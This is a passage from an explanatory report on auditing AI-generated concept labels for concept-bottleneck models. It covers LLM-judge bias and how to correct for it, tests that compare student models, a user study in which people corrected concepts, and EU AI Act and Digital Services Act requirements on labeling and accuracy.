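Experts could concentrate on examples where two labelers disagree, though they would still need to check some of the others. Suppose the labelers disagree on 10% of examples, and the one under audit is wrong on half of those and on 0.5% of the rest. Stratified sampling, using the allocation rule given earlier, would reduce the number of expert judgments needed by about 75%. But if that labeler is wrong on 20% of the disagreements and 5% of the agreements, as could happen when the models share many errors, the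 reduction is only about 8%. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the less favorable case may become more common.

Using a model to judge finished labels can make a labeler look much better than it is. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that LLM judges, especially small ones, tend to approve answers when in doubt. Suppose 60% of a concept's labels are correct, and a judge approves 95% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. It then approves 73% of all the labels.

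If experts have measured the judge's two approval rates, the earlier correction for noisy labels recovers the true figure:

$$\frac{0.73-0.40}{0.95-0.40} = 0.60.$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a fuller version of this correction that allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output. This matters for concept labels because a judge may recognize "mathematics" reliably and "polite tone" poorly.

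Judges can also be inconsistent. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the setting meant to minimize randomness. Taking the most common of several answers would reduce this inconsistency but not a consistent bias.

*Beyond Leaderboards* also cites evidence that judges favor their own output, and recommends choosing a judge from a different family than the model under test. The evidence that judges favor related models is less direct. Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models whose mistakes are similar to their own, and related models often make similar mistakes. That is reason enough not to use Mistral, or a close relative, as the main judge of labels derived from Mistral's tags.

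### Testing the student

Checking the labels can't show what the student learned from them. Researchers could test how much the student's concepts depend on the labeler by training a second student on labels from an unrelated model, keeping the vocabulary, examples and architecture the same. They would also need to train another student on the original labels with a different random seed, because results vary between training runs even when the labels are the same.

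Suppose two students trained on the same labels agree about "polite tone" on 95% of texts, but students trained on different labelers' labels agree on only 80%. The extra 15 points of disagreement probably come from the labels, and expert judgments on the texts where the students disagree would show which student is closer to human usage. If students with the same labeler also agreed on only 80%, the concept would be hard to learn consistently.

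De Santis and colleagues came close to this test when they compared GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, but changing the model also changed the concept names. A second full training run would be very expensive for a large language model. A smaller student model would be a reasonable substitute, although it might copy the labeler's errors differently.

Another test is to edit an example so that only one concept should change. If an editor removes the argument from a report about a trial but keeps the judge, the verdict and the legal vocabulary, the "legal argument" score should fall and the "court proceedings" score should not. Darkening the background of a bird photograph should leave the "striped wing" score unchanged. Auditors would record how often the intended score changes and how often others change with it. These edits can reveal that a model detects a concept by something that usually accompanies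 it, even when a random sample contains few examples of one without the other.

Running the same edits on the labeler helps locate the problem. If the labeler responds correctly and the student doesn't, the mistake probably arose in training, perhaps through leakage. If both respond in the same wrong way, the labels are more likely the cause. People still have to check the edits, especially if an AI made them, because an image model asked to change the lighting may also blur the stripes.

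Users can read the concepts, so they might be able to find the remaining errors themselves. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people in two studies. In one, participants decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant saw ten examples, and the model gave those with AI support the right answer on eight. Some also saw six concepts per example and could correct them.

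| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly detected concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correctly detected concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on examples where they changed at least one concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on the other examples | 83% | 79% |

Participants were more likely to change a wrong concept than a correct one, but they left most wrong concepts alone. There are also more correct concepts than wrong ones. At these rates, if one of the six concepts on an email is wrong, participants would fix an average of 0.22 errors and change 0.45 correct concepts. For the sparrows, the figures are 0.33 and 0.25. Participants may have made some of the changes to see how the prediction would respond, rather than to correct a concept.

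Seeing the concepts still helped somewhat. When the model misjudged an email, participants who could see but not change its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Participants also did better on sparrows when they changed at least one concept, though this may be because more careful participants made more changes. The participants were not experts, and a radiologist might notice more. But the studies used only six concepts, and the researchers had checked that all six were visible in each bird photograph. Users of a model with thousands of concepts would find the task much harder, so their corrections can't replace an audit.

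### Records and legal duties

Other researchers can't repeat an audit without knowing how the labels were made. The developer would need to keep the exact prompts and model versions, the cutoffs for counting a concept as present, and a list of the concepts it removed or merged, with the reason for each. Without a record of the removed concepts, auditors could miss bias introduced by filtering. For example, if an LLM judge found the tags for one dialect incoherent and removed the cluster, the remaining labels wouldn't show the removal.

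The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 sets data governance rules for training, validation and test data, and these explicitly cover annotation and labeling. Developers must state what the data are supposed to measure and examine them for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination or other harm. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must also describe the labeling procedures in the technical documentation.

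These duties apply to high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and to AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules. They don't apply to a model simply because it has a concept bottleneck. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

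Article 10 doesn't set a maximum error rate, require independent expert labels, or mention concepts. A developer could document an AI labeler thoroughly without measuring its recall on a single concept. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but Wei and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which measure to use.

Wei and colleagues found the same gap in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated content moderation. A platform could satisfy the wording with a figure like the keyword filter's 95%. They argue that serving the law's purpose requires precision and recall instead, because false alarms restrict free expression and missed cases leave illegal content online. Even those figures would describe the final moderation decisions, not the concepts, such as "insult", that a bottleneck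 model uses to make them.

Guide Labs has published parts of an audit for Atlas. Its paper names the models, includes prompts for rating the tags and naming the concepts, and gives the thresholds for keeping a cluster. On a 10-point coherence scale, the tags nearest a cluster's center had to score at least 9, a random selection at least 8, and those at the edge at least 7. The paper also shows how average ratings vary across concepts. But it doesn't include a human check of the final labeler, an estimate of recall, error rates by dialect, or a comparison of Steerling-8B with a student trained on another model's labels.
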